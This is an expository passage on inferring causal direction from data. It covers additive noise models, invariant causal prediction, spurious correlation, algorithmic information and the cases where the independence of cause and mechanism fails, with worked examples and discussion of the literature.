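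Exceptions are mathematically rare. For a given function and noise distribution, the distributions of the cause that allow an additive noise model in both directions form a space of at most three dimensions, whereas the space of all distributions has infinitely many. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (Chen, Sun and Du, 2025) extends this result to broader models. For example, the limit is four dimensions if the cause may also change the spread of the noise. But a distribution close to an exception is also hard to classify with a limited sample. The table lists the main models in this family.

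| Model | Form | What the cause may change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-Gaussian | Y = cX + E | the average, in proportion to X |
| Additive noise | Y = f(X) + E | the average, in any way |
| Heteroscedastic noise | Y = f(X) + b(X)E | the average and the spread |
| Post-nonlinear | Y = g(f(X) + E) | the average, before an invertible distortion g |

To apply the additive noise model, an investigator estimates f by regression, computes the residuals (the differences between the observed and predicted effects), and measures how strongly they depend on the supposed cause. The investigator then repeats this with the variables exchanged and usually chooses the direction with the weaker dependence. Mooij and colleagues prove that one version of this rule finds the right direction in large enough samples, provided that the model holds in exactly one direction. Their best version was right on about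 63 per cent of the Tübingen pairs.

Choosing the direction with the weaker dependence always produces an answer, even if the model is wrong in both directions. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, instead test the model separately in each direction, so the data may be compatible with only X → Y, only Y → X, both or neither. If both fit, the sample may be too small or the distribution may be close to an exception. If neither fits, the assumptions are probably wrong. Prakash and colleagues found that common software often reports a direction without a measure of uncertainty.

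Additive noise also makes little sense if the effect is binary. *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (Janzing, Sun and Schölkopf, 2009) proposes choosing the direction with the smoothest conditional distributions, meaning those with the greatest entropy for given averages and correlations. If a binary cause affects a continuous variable, the effect follows a bell curve for each value of the cause, and the two curves have equal width, as with the bags of flour. If a continuous cause affects a binary variable, the cause follows a single bell curve and the probability of the effect is a sigmoid function of the cause. A mixture of two different bell curves is never a bell curve, so the two models agree only if the variables are independent. The paper also considers the day of the year and the temperature, with the days placed on a circle. If the day is the cause,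 the model makes the average temperature follow a sine wave, which is closer to the truth than the model for the reverse direction.

### Why a reverse mechanism would need tuning

An additive noise model that fits only from X to Y is evidence that X causes Y if all mechanisms have additive noise. Many do not, so Y might cause X through another kind of mechanism and the data might fit an additive noise model only from X to Y. Janzing and Bastian Steudel argue in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* that this would take a remarkable coincidence.

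If Y = f(X) + E, the joint density at (x, y) is p(x) times the density of the noise at y − f(x). The noise term depends only on this difference, so raising y by a small amount has the same effect on it as lowering f(x) by that amount. This ties the curvature of the log joint density in y to the way it changes with x and y together. Writing the joint density as p(y)p(x | y) then gives

(log p(y))″ = −∂²/∂y² log p(x | y) − (1/f′(x)) ∂²/∂x∂y log p(x | y),

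where the two primes on the left denote the second derivative. Apart from the slope f′(x), everything on the right belongs to P(X | Y). The equation holds for every x, so the slope at a single point is enough to compute the curvature of log p(y) everywhere. Recovering p(y) itself takes only the slope of log p(y) at one point, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who knows P(X | Y) can therefore describe P(Y) with four numbers: two points and the slopes at them.

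Suppose the parcels cluster around many standard sizes, so that the distribution of the readings has many bumps and takes 500 bits to describe. If each of the four numbers takes 10 bits, P(reading) and P(weight | reading) share at least 460 bits, up to a constant. If the reading caused the weight, the distribution of the readings would have to match the mechanism bump by bump, which the independence principle rules out whatever form the mechanism takes. The argument does not apply to the linear Gaussian case, which satisfies the algorithmic postulate in both directions.

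Janzing and Steudel also prove a version for variables that take finitely many values and only approximately fit the model. This matters because no finite sample can show that the noise is exactly independent. The amount of tuning that the data can demonstrate grows only logarithmically with the sample size.

The argument uses the independence principle to justify the additive noise method, but the principle is a different claim from the independence of the noise, as the river alarm and drug dose examples showed.

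One method even relies on a parameter that the cause and the mechanism share. Mooij and colleagues cite a proof by Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann that a linear Gaussian model becomes identifiable if all its noise terms have equal variances. With two variables, the noise term of the cause is the cause itself, so the effect always has the larger variance, and the variances alone are enough to identify the direction. But the true direction then violates the algorithmic postulate, as in the earlier case where the cause and the noise had the same spread.

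## Constant laws, invariance across settings and spurious correlation

Estimating P(temperature | altitude) from 349 weather stations requires the assumption that height cools the air in the same way at all of them. This rests on a much older assumption, uniformitarianism, which holds that the same natural laws and processes operate at all times and places. Uniformitarianism and the independence principle can each hold without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both describe something that stays the same while other things vary.

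### Constant laws and constant rates

Uniformitarianism comes from geology. In the late eighteenth century, James Hutton argued that processes still at work, such as erosion and the build-up of sediment on the sea floor, had formed the present land. Charles Lyell developed the argument in *Principles of Geology* (1830–1833). William Whewell coined the name "Uniformitarians" in 1832 for the school Lyell led (Dresow 2026, *Lyell, interrupted*).

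Lyell held that both the laws of nature and the rates of geological change were constant, so that mountains had always risen and worn away about as slowly as they do now. In 1831 the geologist Adam Sedgwick objected that fixed laws can bring matter together in combinations that nobody has ever witnessed and produce effects of any strength. T. H. Huxley later compared the earth to a clock. The pendulum swings regularly, but the same clockwork could make the hammer strike at irregular intervals, and the hammer could set off a barrel of gunpowder.

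In 1965 Stephen Jay Gould gave the two ideas separate names. Methodological uniformitarianism holds that the laws of nature are the same everywhere and always, and substantive uniformitarianism holds that rates or material conditions are uniform too. Arthur Holmes's definition of "actualism" from the same year, which *Actualism and uniformitarianism* quotes, also includes constant laws. Even Lyell's opponents had accepted constant laws. However, *Discorditarianism*, a 2026 article in *GSA Today*, describes the substantive view as often incorrect, because feedback and time lags complicate many of the earth's processes.

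### Laws, mechanisms and inputs

Invariance is a narrower claim than constant laws, since it concerns one conditional distribution in a particular set of environments. Constant laws do not guarantee it. Rising air cools by about 1 degree per 100 metres while it is dry, but only about half as fast once water vapour condenses in it, because condensation releases heat. Temperature therefore tends to fall more steeply with height in a desert than in a rainforest, although the physics is the same. P(temperature | altitude) does not condition on humidity, so it averages over the humidity in each place and can differ between places.

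*Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) gives three conditions that together make P(effect | direct causes) invariant. The function that computes the effect from its causes and the noise must be the same in every environment, the noise must have the same distribution in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the causes. Constant laws can guarantee at most the first condition. Humidity is part of the noise in this example, and the laws of nature don't make every country equally humid.

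A mechanism can also drift while remaining independent of the cause. The spring of a parcel scale weakens with age, so the same parcel gives a higher reading in December than in January, but the state of the spring still gives no information about the parcels. It would if heavy parcels wore the spring out, because depots that handle heavier parcels would then have weaker springs. Drift unrelated to the cause is consistent with the principle, and in the setting of the causal de Finetti theorem it even provides evidence about the causal direction.

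Conversely, a mechanism can stay constant while somebody tunes the input to it. Suppose a loudspeaker has reproduced bass notes at half strength for ten years, and a technician therefore doubles the bass in every recording. P(sound | signal) is invariant, since the speaker responds to any given signal as it always did. But someone could infer the speaker's weakness from the signals, so cause and mechanism share information. Organisms adapted to their surroundings pose the same problem.

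The independence principle borrows from uniformitarianism the idea of a stable mechanism that many separate cases can reveal. Ichien and Cheng, in *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, connect this idea to David Hume's observation that experience is useful only if the future resembles the past. They argue that people can apply causal knowledge in a new context only by assuming that some causes operate there as they did in the original one.

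The independence principle can distinguish cause from effect, which uniformity alone cannot do. If nothing ever changed, P(altitude | temperature) would be as stable as P(temperature | altitude), but the principle could still distinguish them, even with only one environment.

### Four sources of spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a dependence between two variables that does not arise from either one affecting the other. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the dependence go away for some of its usual sources but not for others.

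| Source | Example | Does more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Storks and births, both more numerous in larger countries | No |
| Selection | Anxiety and weight among people with the same blood pressure | No |
| Shared trends | Venetian sea levels and British bread prices | Not while both keep rising |
| Chance | Patterns in random digits | Yes, for a pattern chosen in advance |

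Papineau's selection example has the same structure as the one with the empty battery and the broken starter motor. Anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure, so among people with the same blood pressure, the anxious ones tend to weigh less, even if anxiety and weight are unrelated in the population.

Chance produces patterns in any large enough dataset. In *Spurious, Emergent Laws in Number Worlds*, Calude and Svozil (2019) call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated string. They cite van der Waerden's theorem, which implies that, for any chosen number, every sufficiently long binary string, random or not, contains that many equally spaced identical digits. For example, every string of nine binary digits contains three. The string 00110011 does not, but adding a ninth digit completes such a pattern whether the digit is 0 (positions 1, 5 and 9) or 1 (positions 7,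 8 and 9).

Calude and Svozil take this to suggest that the laws found by science are merely local patterns of this kind. That seems too strong, because the theorem guarantees that some pattern exists somewhere in the data, but not that a pattern found in the first half will continue in the second.

### Why confounded associations break

Suppose that 80 per cent of large regions and 20 per cent of small ones have many storks. Many births occur in 90 per cent of large regions and 10 per cent of small ones, whether or not they have many storks. The table compares three settings. In the first, half of the regions are large, and in the second, a fifth are. In the third, half are large, but conservationists have decided by coin toss which regions get many storks.

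| | Half large | One-fifth large | Storks placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(many storks) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| P(many births given many storks) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(many births given few storks) | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| P(many births given large) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(many births given small) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The number of storks in a region helps to predict births only because it helps to predict the region's size. How well it predicts size depends on the share of large regions and on where storks nest, so a change in either alters the association between storks and births but not P(births | size).

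A spurious association produced by a confounder will persist in any setting where the confounder's distribution and its effects stay the same. Finding the same association in two similar countries is therefore weak evidence of causation. An association that fails to hold in another setting isn't proof of confounding either, since a real causal mechanism may have changed.

Confounding can also show up as a failure of the independence principle. When the share of large regions falls, P(storks) and P(births | storks) change together, and so do P(births) and P(storks | births). In data from many settings with different shares of large regions, cause and mechanism would therefore appear connected whichever variable is taken as the cause.

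### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn the contrast between the rows of this table into a method for finding the direct causes of a chosen target variable. It has three steps:

1. List the variables that might cause the target.
2. For every subset of them, including the empty one, test whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in all environments.
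3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

With births as the target and the first two settings as environments, the empty subset fails because the overall share of regions with many births falls from 0.50 to 0.26. The subset with only storks also fails. The subset with only size passes, and so does the subset with both size and storks, because storks add no information about births once the size is known. Size is the only variable in both of the subsets that pass, so the method returns size.

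The guarantee against false discoveries follows from the third step. The complete set of direct causes should pass, because the target's conditional distribution given those causes is invariant. If that set passes, the method cannot report any variable outside it, because it reports only variables that appear in every subset that passed. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset 5 per cent of the time, the method reports a false cause at most 5 per cent of the time.

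The method requires that no environment acts directly on the target and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable confounds it. The investigator does not need to know what changed between the environments or assume faithfulness. If the environments are all identical, the empty subset passes the invariance test, so the method reports no causes.

In the earlier comparison of two countries, P(warm | low) was 0.8 in both, but the share of low cities differed. When temperature is the target, altitude passes the invariance test and the empty subset fails, so the method reports altitude as a cause. When altitude is the target, no subset passes. This suggests that the countries differ in what determines altitude, which breaks the rule against acting on the target.

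Peters and colleagues also examine experiments in which biologists knocked out single genes and measured the activity of the others. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, which rules out the empty subset. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, though failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

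Data from different environments can also distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) uses a chain X → Y → W with linear effects and Gaussian noise. The graphs X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W would fit the same data equally well, but in both, changing X has no effect on W. Suppose X varies more in a second environment and the other mechanisms are the same. As in the comparison of countries, P(Y | X) then stays the same while P(Y) and P(X | Y) both change, which favours the chain.

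### What invariance identifies

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes every subset of variables that passes the invariance test with unlimited data. Under two conditions on the environments, these are exactly the subsets that contain all the direct causes of the target and none of its effects. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but not the only one, as the example of size and storks showed.

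One condition excludes effects of the target. Suppose sales of cots depend on births. If the relation between births and cot sales is the same in every environment, size and cot sales together will pass the invariance test, even though cot sales don't cause births. The other condition requires the environments to expose every direct cause. This can fail if a shift in one cause pushes the target so close to its maximum that the remaining causes no longer affect it.

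Patel's simulations agreed with the theory when the estimates were accurate, but the tests were unreliable. Two natural test designs, set to reject invariant subsets 5 per cent of the time, rejected them 49.3 and 100 per cent of the time. Even the best design made this error too often. This undermines the guarantee, which depends on the set of direct causes passing the test.

*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses "invariance principle" for a weaker assumption. The function that produces each variable from its causes and its noise stays fixed, but the distribution of the noise may change, much as the desert and the rainforest have the same physics but different humidity. P(effect | cause) can then differ in every environment, in which case invariant causal prediction would find nothing. Montagna and Locatello prove that one base environment and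 two others are still enough to identify the whole causal graph, however many variables it has. Earlier results needed more environments as the number of variables grew, or strong assumptions such as Gaussian noise.

With two variables, the argument starts from the slope of the log density in each environment, taken with respect to each variable. Subtracting the slopes in the other environments from those in the base environment removes a term that reflects only how the function stretches the noise. For the effect, each difference is the product of a factor that depends on the function and one that depends on the effect's own noise. Dividing one difference by another cancels the first factor, so the ratio depends only on the effect's own noise and is statistically independent of the cause. The ratio for the cause depends on both noises, so it is not independent of the effect.

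The theorem assumes that there are no confounders or selection, that each variable's noise can be recovered from the data, and that every noise distribution changes in a sufficiently varied way. Montagna and Locatello tested their algorithm only on synthetic data. Their motivating example is David Card and Alan Krueger's study comparing employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania, which did not.

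### Sea levels and bread prices

Shared trends have troubled statisticians for over a century. In 1901 R. H. Hooker separated the trends in marriage rates and trade from their shorter oscillations, and in 1926 Udny Yule asked why nonsensical correlations sometimes appear between time series. Elliott Sober used such a correlation to argue against Reichenbach's principle, most fully in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001). San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* reproduces Sober's illustrative figures.

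| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are below average before year 5 and above average in years 5 to 8. Each is above average half of the time, and they are always above average together, whereas if they were independent this would happen only a quarter of the time. Sober considers three explanations: a hidden common cause, an unrepresentative sample, and a mixture of periods with different probabilities. He assumes that there is no common cause, and he rejects the unrepresentative sample because a longer series would show the same pattern. This leaves the mixture, which produces a correlation without a common cause.

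The philosophers who replied to Sober disagree about where his argument goes wrong. Kevin Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the probability model behind it, and denies that Sober has established a correlation. Daniel Steel shows that mixing data from different periods can produce a real dependence. He accepts the counterexample but thinks Reichenbach's principle does not apply to series whose probabilities change over time.

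San Pedro points out that the event "the year is later than average" screens off the correlation, as a common cause would. But it is hard to see how a date could cause anything, and San Pedro suggests that the correlation is purely formal and may need no causal explanation. Papineau objects that the correlation links features of the same year, whereas the laws behind each series link one year to the next. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, criticizes both attempts to explain the counterexample away and claims that it makes no practical difference, and proposes a revised principle.

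All of them could agree that the trends produce the pattern and that neither quantity affects the other. They disagree about whether Reichenbach's principle was meant to cover such data. The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. The correlation between the two rows is 0.99, but between the yearly changes it is only 0.47. The remaining correlation depends on the step from year 4 to year 5, when the sea rose by three units and the price by four. In every other year the sea rose by exactly one unit, so without that step its changes could not correlate with anything.

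Treating the two halves of the table as separate environments would not help, because they have no sea levels in common to compare. The level was between 22 and 25 in the first half and between 28 and 31 in the second. Patel notes that invariance is meaningful only where the environments overlap.

### Coincidence measured in bits

Algorithmic mutual information gives another way to judge such coincidences. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, beginning 1100100100001111110, which are the digits of π. Someone who didn't recognize them would feel certain that the two people had communicated. But a short program generates these digits, so the two strings share little information despite their length, and each person could have thought of π independently. If the strings had been records of coin tosses, they would have shared about 1,000 bits, and some causal connection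 would have been the only reasonable explanation.

The same reasoning applies to sea level and bread prices. Suppose that over 200 years both go from below average to above average once and stay there. Describing either record takes little more than the year of the switch, or about 8 bits, so two records that agree in all 200 years share about 8 bits of information. Two matching records of 200 coin tosses would share about 200 bits.

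Ordinary statistical tests can also miss real connections. A well-encrypted message looks unrelated to the original, and cryptographers believe that no efficient test can reveal the connection without the key. Anyone who finds the key can compute one text from the other, which makes their shared information obvious.

The amount of information that two objects share also depends on what the investigator treats as background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people agree at about 99.9 per cent of their roughly 3 billion positions, which is overwhelming evidence of a common origin in the human species. Given a description of what human genomes have in common, a program needs far fewer bits to describe each person's genome, and unrelated people share few of those bits. If two genomes still share a substantial number of them, the two people probably have a more recent common ancestor, such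 as a grandparent. In ordinary statistics too, whether height is related to income depends on whether the data include children.

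## Arguments for the principle and the cases where it fails

The main argument for the independence principle has two premises:

1. Two objects share algorithmic information, meaning that compressing them together saves bits, only if something links them causally.
2. Nothing causally links whatever set the distribution of the cause to whatever set the mechanism.

It follows that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism share no algorithmic information. In the cities example, history and geology determined how many cities lie at low altitude, while the physics of air determines how temperature falls with altitude. The argument is valid, but both premises are empirical claims with exceptions.

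### Shared information without a causal link

The premise that shared information requires a causal link extends Reichenbach's principle from events to single objects. Janzing and Schölkopf state a Markov condition for such objects, and the premise follows from it. For example, two texts should share no information if they have no common causes and neither influenced the other.

Small coincidences break this rule. *Don't Confound Yourself* (Kaltenpoth, 2024) gives the case of two strings of digits drawn separately with the same uneven probability of a 1. Suppose two people toss different coins 1,000 times, and both coins land heads 70 per cent of the time. The results are statistically independent, but either record can be used to estimate the bias, which shortens the description of the other by a few bits. A faulty press that made both coins would be a causal link, but if the coins have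 the same bias by accident, nothing links them and the rule fails.

Larger coincidences are very unlikely. The probability that two separate series of fair coin tosses share k bits of information by chance is at most about one in 2^k, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. The premise is therefore much safer for a mechanism that takes hundreds of bits to describe than for one with two rounded parameters, like the one in the table of cities.

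### Separate origins

In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023) explain why cause and mechanism can usually be treated as having unconnected origins, even though everything on earth has a common past and gravity acts between all objects. All physical forces weaken with distance outside the atomic nucleus. Ordinary objects are electrically neutral, and the earth's gravity is much stronger than that of anything nearby. Contact also destroys old connections. For example, two gas molecules have correlated momenta just after they collide, but later collisions with other molecules soon make the momenta independent again.

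These reasons apply best when the cause and the mechanism come from physically separate systems. They are weaker when the same people, organisms or institutions shape both.

### Initial states and physical laws

In physics, the cause can be the initial state of a system and the mechanism the law that turns it into the final state. Janzing and colleagues postulate that the two share no algorithmic information if the preparation of the state involved no knowledge of the mechanism. From this they prove that the state cannot become simpler. Let s be the initial state and D the law, including the time for which it acts. Suppose that D is one-to-one, so that different initial states always lead to different final states D(s). D\* is the shortest program for D. Up to a constant:

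1. K(s) = K(s | D\*), because the state and the law share no information.
2. K(s | D\*) = K(D(s) | D\*), because anyone who has a one-to-one law can compute the final state from the initial state and the initial state from the final one.
3. K(D(s) | D\*) ≤ K(D(s)), because having the law never makes the final state harder to describe.

Therefore K(s) ≤ K(D(s)). Janzing and colleagues follow the physicist Charles Bennett in treating the complexity of an exactly known microscopic state as its entropy. The theorem then resembles the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system does not decrease.

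They illustrate the theorem with a gas on a grid, where each cell holds one particle or none. Suppose the grid has 100 × 100 cells and the particles fill a corner block of 64 × 32. The two side lengths describe this state in 11 bits. Describing a patternless scatter of the same 2,048 particles takes about 7,300 bits. The theorem allows a one-to-one law to turn the block into the scatter, but rules out the reverse for any law that shares no information with the scatter.

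However, a law cannot add more complexity than it contains. If a short rule acts a million times in a row, the initial state, the rule and the number of repetitions together describe the final state. The number of repetitions adds only about 20 bits, even if the gas looks thoroughly mixed. Wojciech Zurek had already derived this logarithmic growth for systems that start in a simple state. Reaching 7,300 bits requires a law that is itself complicated, such as one that includes irregular obstacles.

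The uneven wall in the earlier example is an obstacle of this kind. Its shape determines a one-to-one function from each particle's incoming position to its returning position. No machine could reverse the process without access to the wall's shape.

The positions become less evenly spread in that example, but this is not always so. *Entanglement, Complexity, and Causal Asymmetry in Quantum Theories* (Williams, 2022) describes a variant in which a narrow beam hits a jagged obstacle and comes back scattered, so the spread increases. Running either process backwards would require preparing the particles to fit the obstacle.

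### The arrow of time

A one-to-one law works equally well in reverse, so the asymmetry in the theorem has to come from the postulate, which applies only to initial states. Assuming instead that final states share no information with the law would let us prove, in the same three steps, that complexity never increases. The theorem therefore assumes one difference between past and future and derives another from it. It still assumes less than Zurek's result, which requires a simple initial state, because it holds for any initial state that is independent of the law. If the initial state is already as complex as possible, as in a fully mixed gas, its complexity cannot rise and the theorem does not indicate a direction of time.

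Williams considers the postulate so weak that it is "nearly tautological", and defends it with an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. To explain why a gas has spread out, we can start from almost any microscopic arrangement with the particles in one corner, which we can pick without knowing how particles move. To explain in the opposite direction why a gas is in the corner, we would have to start from one of the rare spread-out arrangements that later gather there. These arrangements have in common only that the law will bring their particles to the corner, and a slight change in the law would replace them with completely different ones. Maudlin concludes that an explanation must start from a state that we can specify without using the law's results.

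This is a good reason to explain the spread-out gas by the gas in the corner, but it doesn't explain why such specifiable states lie in the past rather than the future.

Williams accepts that the cause comes before the effect in these examples, and that the belief that causes come first may be what makes the principle plausible. But the same kind of method works on data without a time order, such as altitude and temperature, so Williams thinks it detects causal direction first and temporal direction only as a consequence.

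Williams also extends the theorem to quantum systems. The complexity of a quantum state is then the length of the shortest description of a circuit that prepares it to a chosen accuracy, and the same three steps show that it cannot decrease. Williams connects this to the fact that interactions almost always entangle quantum systems rather than disentangle them, and concludes that there are causes and effects even in microscopic physics with reversible laws. Papineau disagrees. He thinks causation depends on coarse-grained, macroscopic structure, and that a purely fundamental description leaves it out.

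### Causes adjusted to their mechanisms

The postulate excludes causes that somebody set using knowledge of the mechanism, and such causes are common. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by one point per milligram up to 40 milligrams and has no further effect above that. Doctors who have read the trials prescribe about 40 milligrams to most patients, and they would prescribe about 25 if the effect levelled off there instead. The distribution of doses therefore peaks where the response curve bends, so knowing one allows a shorter description of the other.

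The dose still causes the fall in blood pressure. The shared information correctly indicates another causal link, in which the mechanism affects the trial results that doctors use to choose doses. But a method that considers only whether dose causes blood pressure or blood pressure causes dose cannot represent that link.

Evolution can adjust the mechanism to the cause. Suppose an insect's eye responds most steeply to changes in brightness around the levels that are common where it lives, so that it uses every part of its response range equally often. If brightness and response are both scaled from 0 to 1, the slope of the response curve at each brightness then equals the density of that brightness. Information-geometric causal inference, a slope-based method, identifies the less evenly spread variable as the effect. Unless all brightness levels were equally common, it would give the wrong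 direction, with the eye's response causing the brightness of the surroundings.

An adjustment causes these methods to err if it evens out the effect, but not if it makes the effect more uneven. In the earlier mixing desk example, the trace method chose the wrong direction when an engineer turned up the two quiet microphones fourfold. If the engineer had turned up the two loud ones instead, the measure of violation would have been 0.39 in the causal direction and −0.84 in the reverse. The method chooses the direction with the value closer to zero, so it would have been right.

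Feedback can gradually make a cause depend on the mechanism it acts through. Suppose a shop sells 100 − 10p umbrellas a month at a price of p euros in one town, and 100 − 5p in another. Revenue is highest at 5 euros in the first town and at 10 euros in the second. New shopkeepers guess, so at first local demand can't be inferred from their prices. After a few years of adjusting prices to sales, shops charge close to the best price for their town, and the demand curve can be inferred from the price. Similarly, particles that hit the same wall twice would not be independent of it at the second collision, because their positions after the first already contain information about it.

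How much feedback matters depends on the time period. Weinberger and colleagues give the example of rainfall and crops. Farming may affect the climate in the long run, but over five years its influence on rainfall is negligible, so rainfall counts as an outside cause.

Selection can produce the same match without any causal link. Suppose each shopkeeper tosses a coin to set a permanent price of 5 or 10 euros, and only shops with the best price for their town survive. Among the survivors, the price reveals the demand curve, although demand never influenced any price. Here the premise about separate origins is true, but the premise that shared information requires a causal link is false. Papineau argues similarly that when we look only at cases with a particular effect, the laws stay the same, but the exogenous terms (influences from outside the system) are no longer independent.

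A physical constant such as the strength of gravity can also connect cause and mechanism. Suppose a rubber ball always rebounds to half the height it is dropped from. Dropped from 2 metres, it hits the ground at about 6.3 metres per second on the earth and 2.5 on the moon, and rebounds to 1 metre in both places. The speed causes the rebound, but stronger gravity both raises the speed and lowers the rebound from any given speed. P(speed) and P(rebound | speed) therefore differ between the earth and the moon, while P(rebound) is the same if the experimenter uses the same drop heights. A method that compares environments would conclude that the rebound causes the speed.

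### The choice of variables

The principle can also fail when a variable is too coarse. Weinberger and colleagues call a cause ambiguous when two interventions that set it to the same value have different results because they produce that value in different ways. Suppose that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one of which raises the risk of heart disease by as much as the other lowers it. Higher totals then go with more disease in a population where only the harmful kind varies, and with less disease where only the protective kind varies. Whatever determines the distribution of total cholesterol therefore also determines P(disease | total), so the two do not have separate origins, as the principle assumes they do. Measuring the two kinds separately solves the problem.

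Describing a system in too much detail can harm causal inference as much as describing it in too little. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may depend on where its owner sits, because of gravity, but positions rounded to the tenth decimal place would show no such dependence. Rounding thus creates the effective independence that causal inference needs.

Some variables are poor choices because they overlap. Suppose q and p are independent quantities with variances of 4 and 1, and an investigator records only their sum and their difference. Neither recorded variable causes the other, but they have a covariance of 3 because both are made from q and p.

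For some systems, the principle may fail under every choice of variables. Weinberger and colleagues discuss a hypothetical gene network in which switching off any one gene changes the causal relations throughout it. They take this as a sign that the description may be at the wrong level. If no level does better, they doubt that it makes sense to speak of the network's causal structure at all.

### Hidden common causes

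If an unobserved variable Z causes both X and Y, as in the example of storks and births, the principle usually fails in both directions. It holds for the true mechanisms, so P(Z), P(X | Z) and P(Y | Z) share no information. But P(X) is the average of P(X | Z) over the values of Z, and P(Y | X) depends on P(Z | X), which is also determined by P(Z) and P(X | Z). P(X) and P(Y | X) therefore share information because they depend on the same parameters, and so do P(Y) and P(X | Y) by the same reasoning.

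In the flour example, suppose that a fair coin sends each bag to one of two production lines, and that nobody records which. Bags from the two lines differ on average in weight X and thickness Y. Each variable forms two bell curves of equal width, so three numbers describe it (a centre, a shift and a spread). As before, each number takes 10 bits.

| Model | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
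| Hidden line causes both | weight given line, 30 bits | thickness given line, 30 bits | 60 bits |
| Weight causes thickness | weight, 30 bits | thickness given weight, 50 bits | 80 bits |
| Thickness causes weight | thickness, 30 bits | weight given thickness, 50 bits | 80 bits |

Each conditional takes 50 bits because it needs the three numbers for one variable plus the centre and steepness of the sigmoid curve that predicts the line from the other variable. Those last two numbers can be calculated from the marginal distribution, so the description in each direction repeats 20 bits.

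Kaltenpoth turns this into a test. If a model with a hidden common cause gives a shorter description than the best model without one, he treats that as evidence of confounding. He conjectures that including the hidden variable simplifies the description of most confounded distributions.

He also notes that the test misses the confounder when X and Y are exact multiples of the same Gaussian variable, X = aZ and Y = bZ. This happens because two numbers describe the observed pair, the variance of X and the ratio b/a, while the true model needs three, a, b and the variance of Z. Kaltenpoth considers confounding almost impossible to distinguish from direct causation when few variables are observed. Telling them apart becomes easier when the same hidden cause affects many variables, because it leaves a pattern across all of them.

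If independence is violated in both directions, we can't identify the source from the violation alone. Confounding can produce such a violation, but so can selection, or doctors who match doses to a response curve. Kaltenpoth notes that solutions for confounding do not carry over to selection, and handles selection with separate assumptions about the distribution before selection.

### Fact, definition or axiom

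Weinberger and colleagues regard the independence principle as a contingent fact about our world. They count it as part of the "worldly infrastructure" of causation, along with the existence of independent variables, the possibility of interventions and the fact that large-scale behaviour seldom depends on microscopic detail. They compare causal reasoning to human vision, which infers shapes from shading on the assumption that light comes from above. Vision works because this assumption is usually correct, even though it is not necessarily true.

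Their main argument is that causal discovery methods succeed and nobody has proposed another explanation for this. They consider it stronger than the usual case for believing scientific theories, because we can often observe the infrastructure directly. This is more convincing for some parts of the infrastructure than others. Anyone can check that the colour of a philosopher's socks is independent of a Parisian's breakfast, but nobody can observe that a distribution and a mechanism share no information. Support for the independence principle must therefore come mainly from the success of methods that use it. One such method is right on 63 per cent of the Tübingen pairs, so the principle could have many exceptions.

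They also accept that causal analysis may not work for some systems. In general relativity, matter seems to cause the curvature of spacetime, but part of the description of the matter already depends on that curvature, so it is unclear what it would mean to change one without changing the law that relates them.

Papineau treats independence as part of what causation is. He proposes that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose exogenous terms are statistically independent. Suppose that weight W and anxiety A are independent and that blood pressure is H = W + A. Rearranging this as W = H − A puts blood pressure before weight, but the exogenous terms are then W + A for blood pressure and −A for weight. Both contain A, so they are dependent, and the rearranged system does not give the causal order.

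This account supports independent noise more than it supports the independence principle, because the account assumes nothing about the form of the laws or their coefficients. Papineau discusses contraceptive pills, which promote thrombosis directly but also reduce it by preventing pregnancy, another cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, he would still count the pill as a cause. Under the independence principle, by contrast, such a precise match between coefficients is evidence against the proposed causal graph.

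Kungurtsev, Christov Moore and colleagues (2025), in *"Cause" is Mechanistic Narrative within Scientific Domains*, reject the whole approach. They argue that causal machine learning adopts statistical independence criteria as axioms "without any reasoned certification" that these are true. They are criticizing the inference of causal graphs from conditional independence tests, but the same objection could apply to the independence principle. They could not find a single application of this method to real data in which the resulting graph passed all its conditional independence tests. In their view, a cause is whatever mechanism a science uses to explain change, and establishing one takes consistent evidence from several fields.

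Their objection is too strong as a description of the literature, since the arguments from separate origins and from success are both reasons for the principle, and both could turn out to be wrong. It is stronger against the assumption that the data include every common cause. Kungurtsev and colleagues point out that that assumption is rarely true of open systems, and Kaltenpoth, who works within causal discovery, agrees that researchers almost never measure all the relevant variables.

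## Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with codes and compressors

The case for the independence principle rests largely on the success of methods that use it. Many of these methods follow the algorithmic formulation, in which the causal direction has the shorter description. None of them computes the length of that description, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

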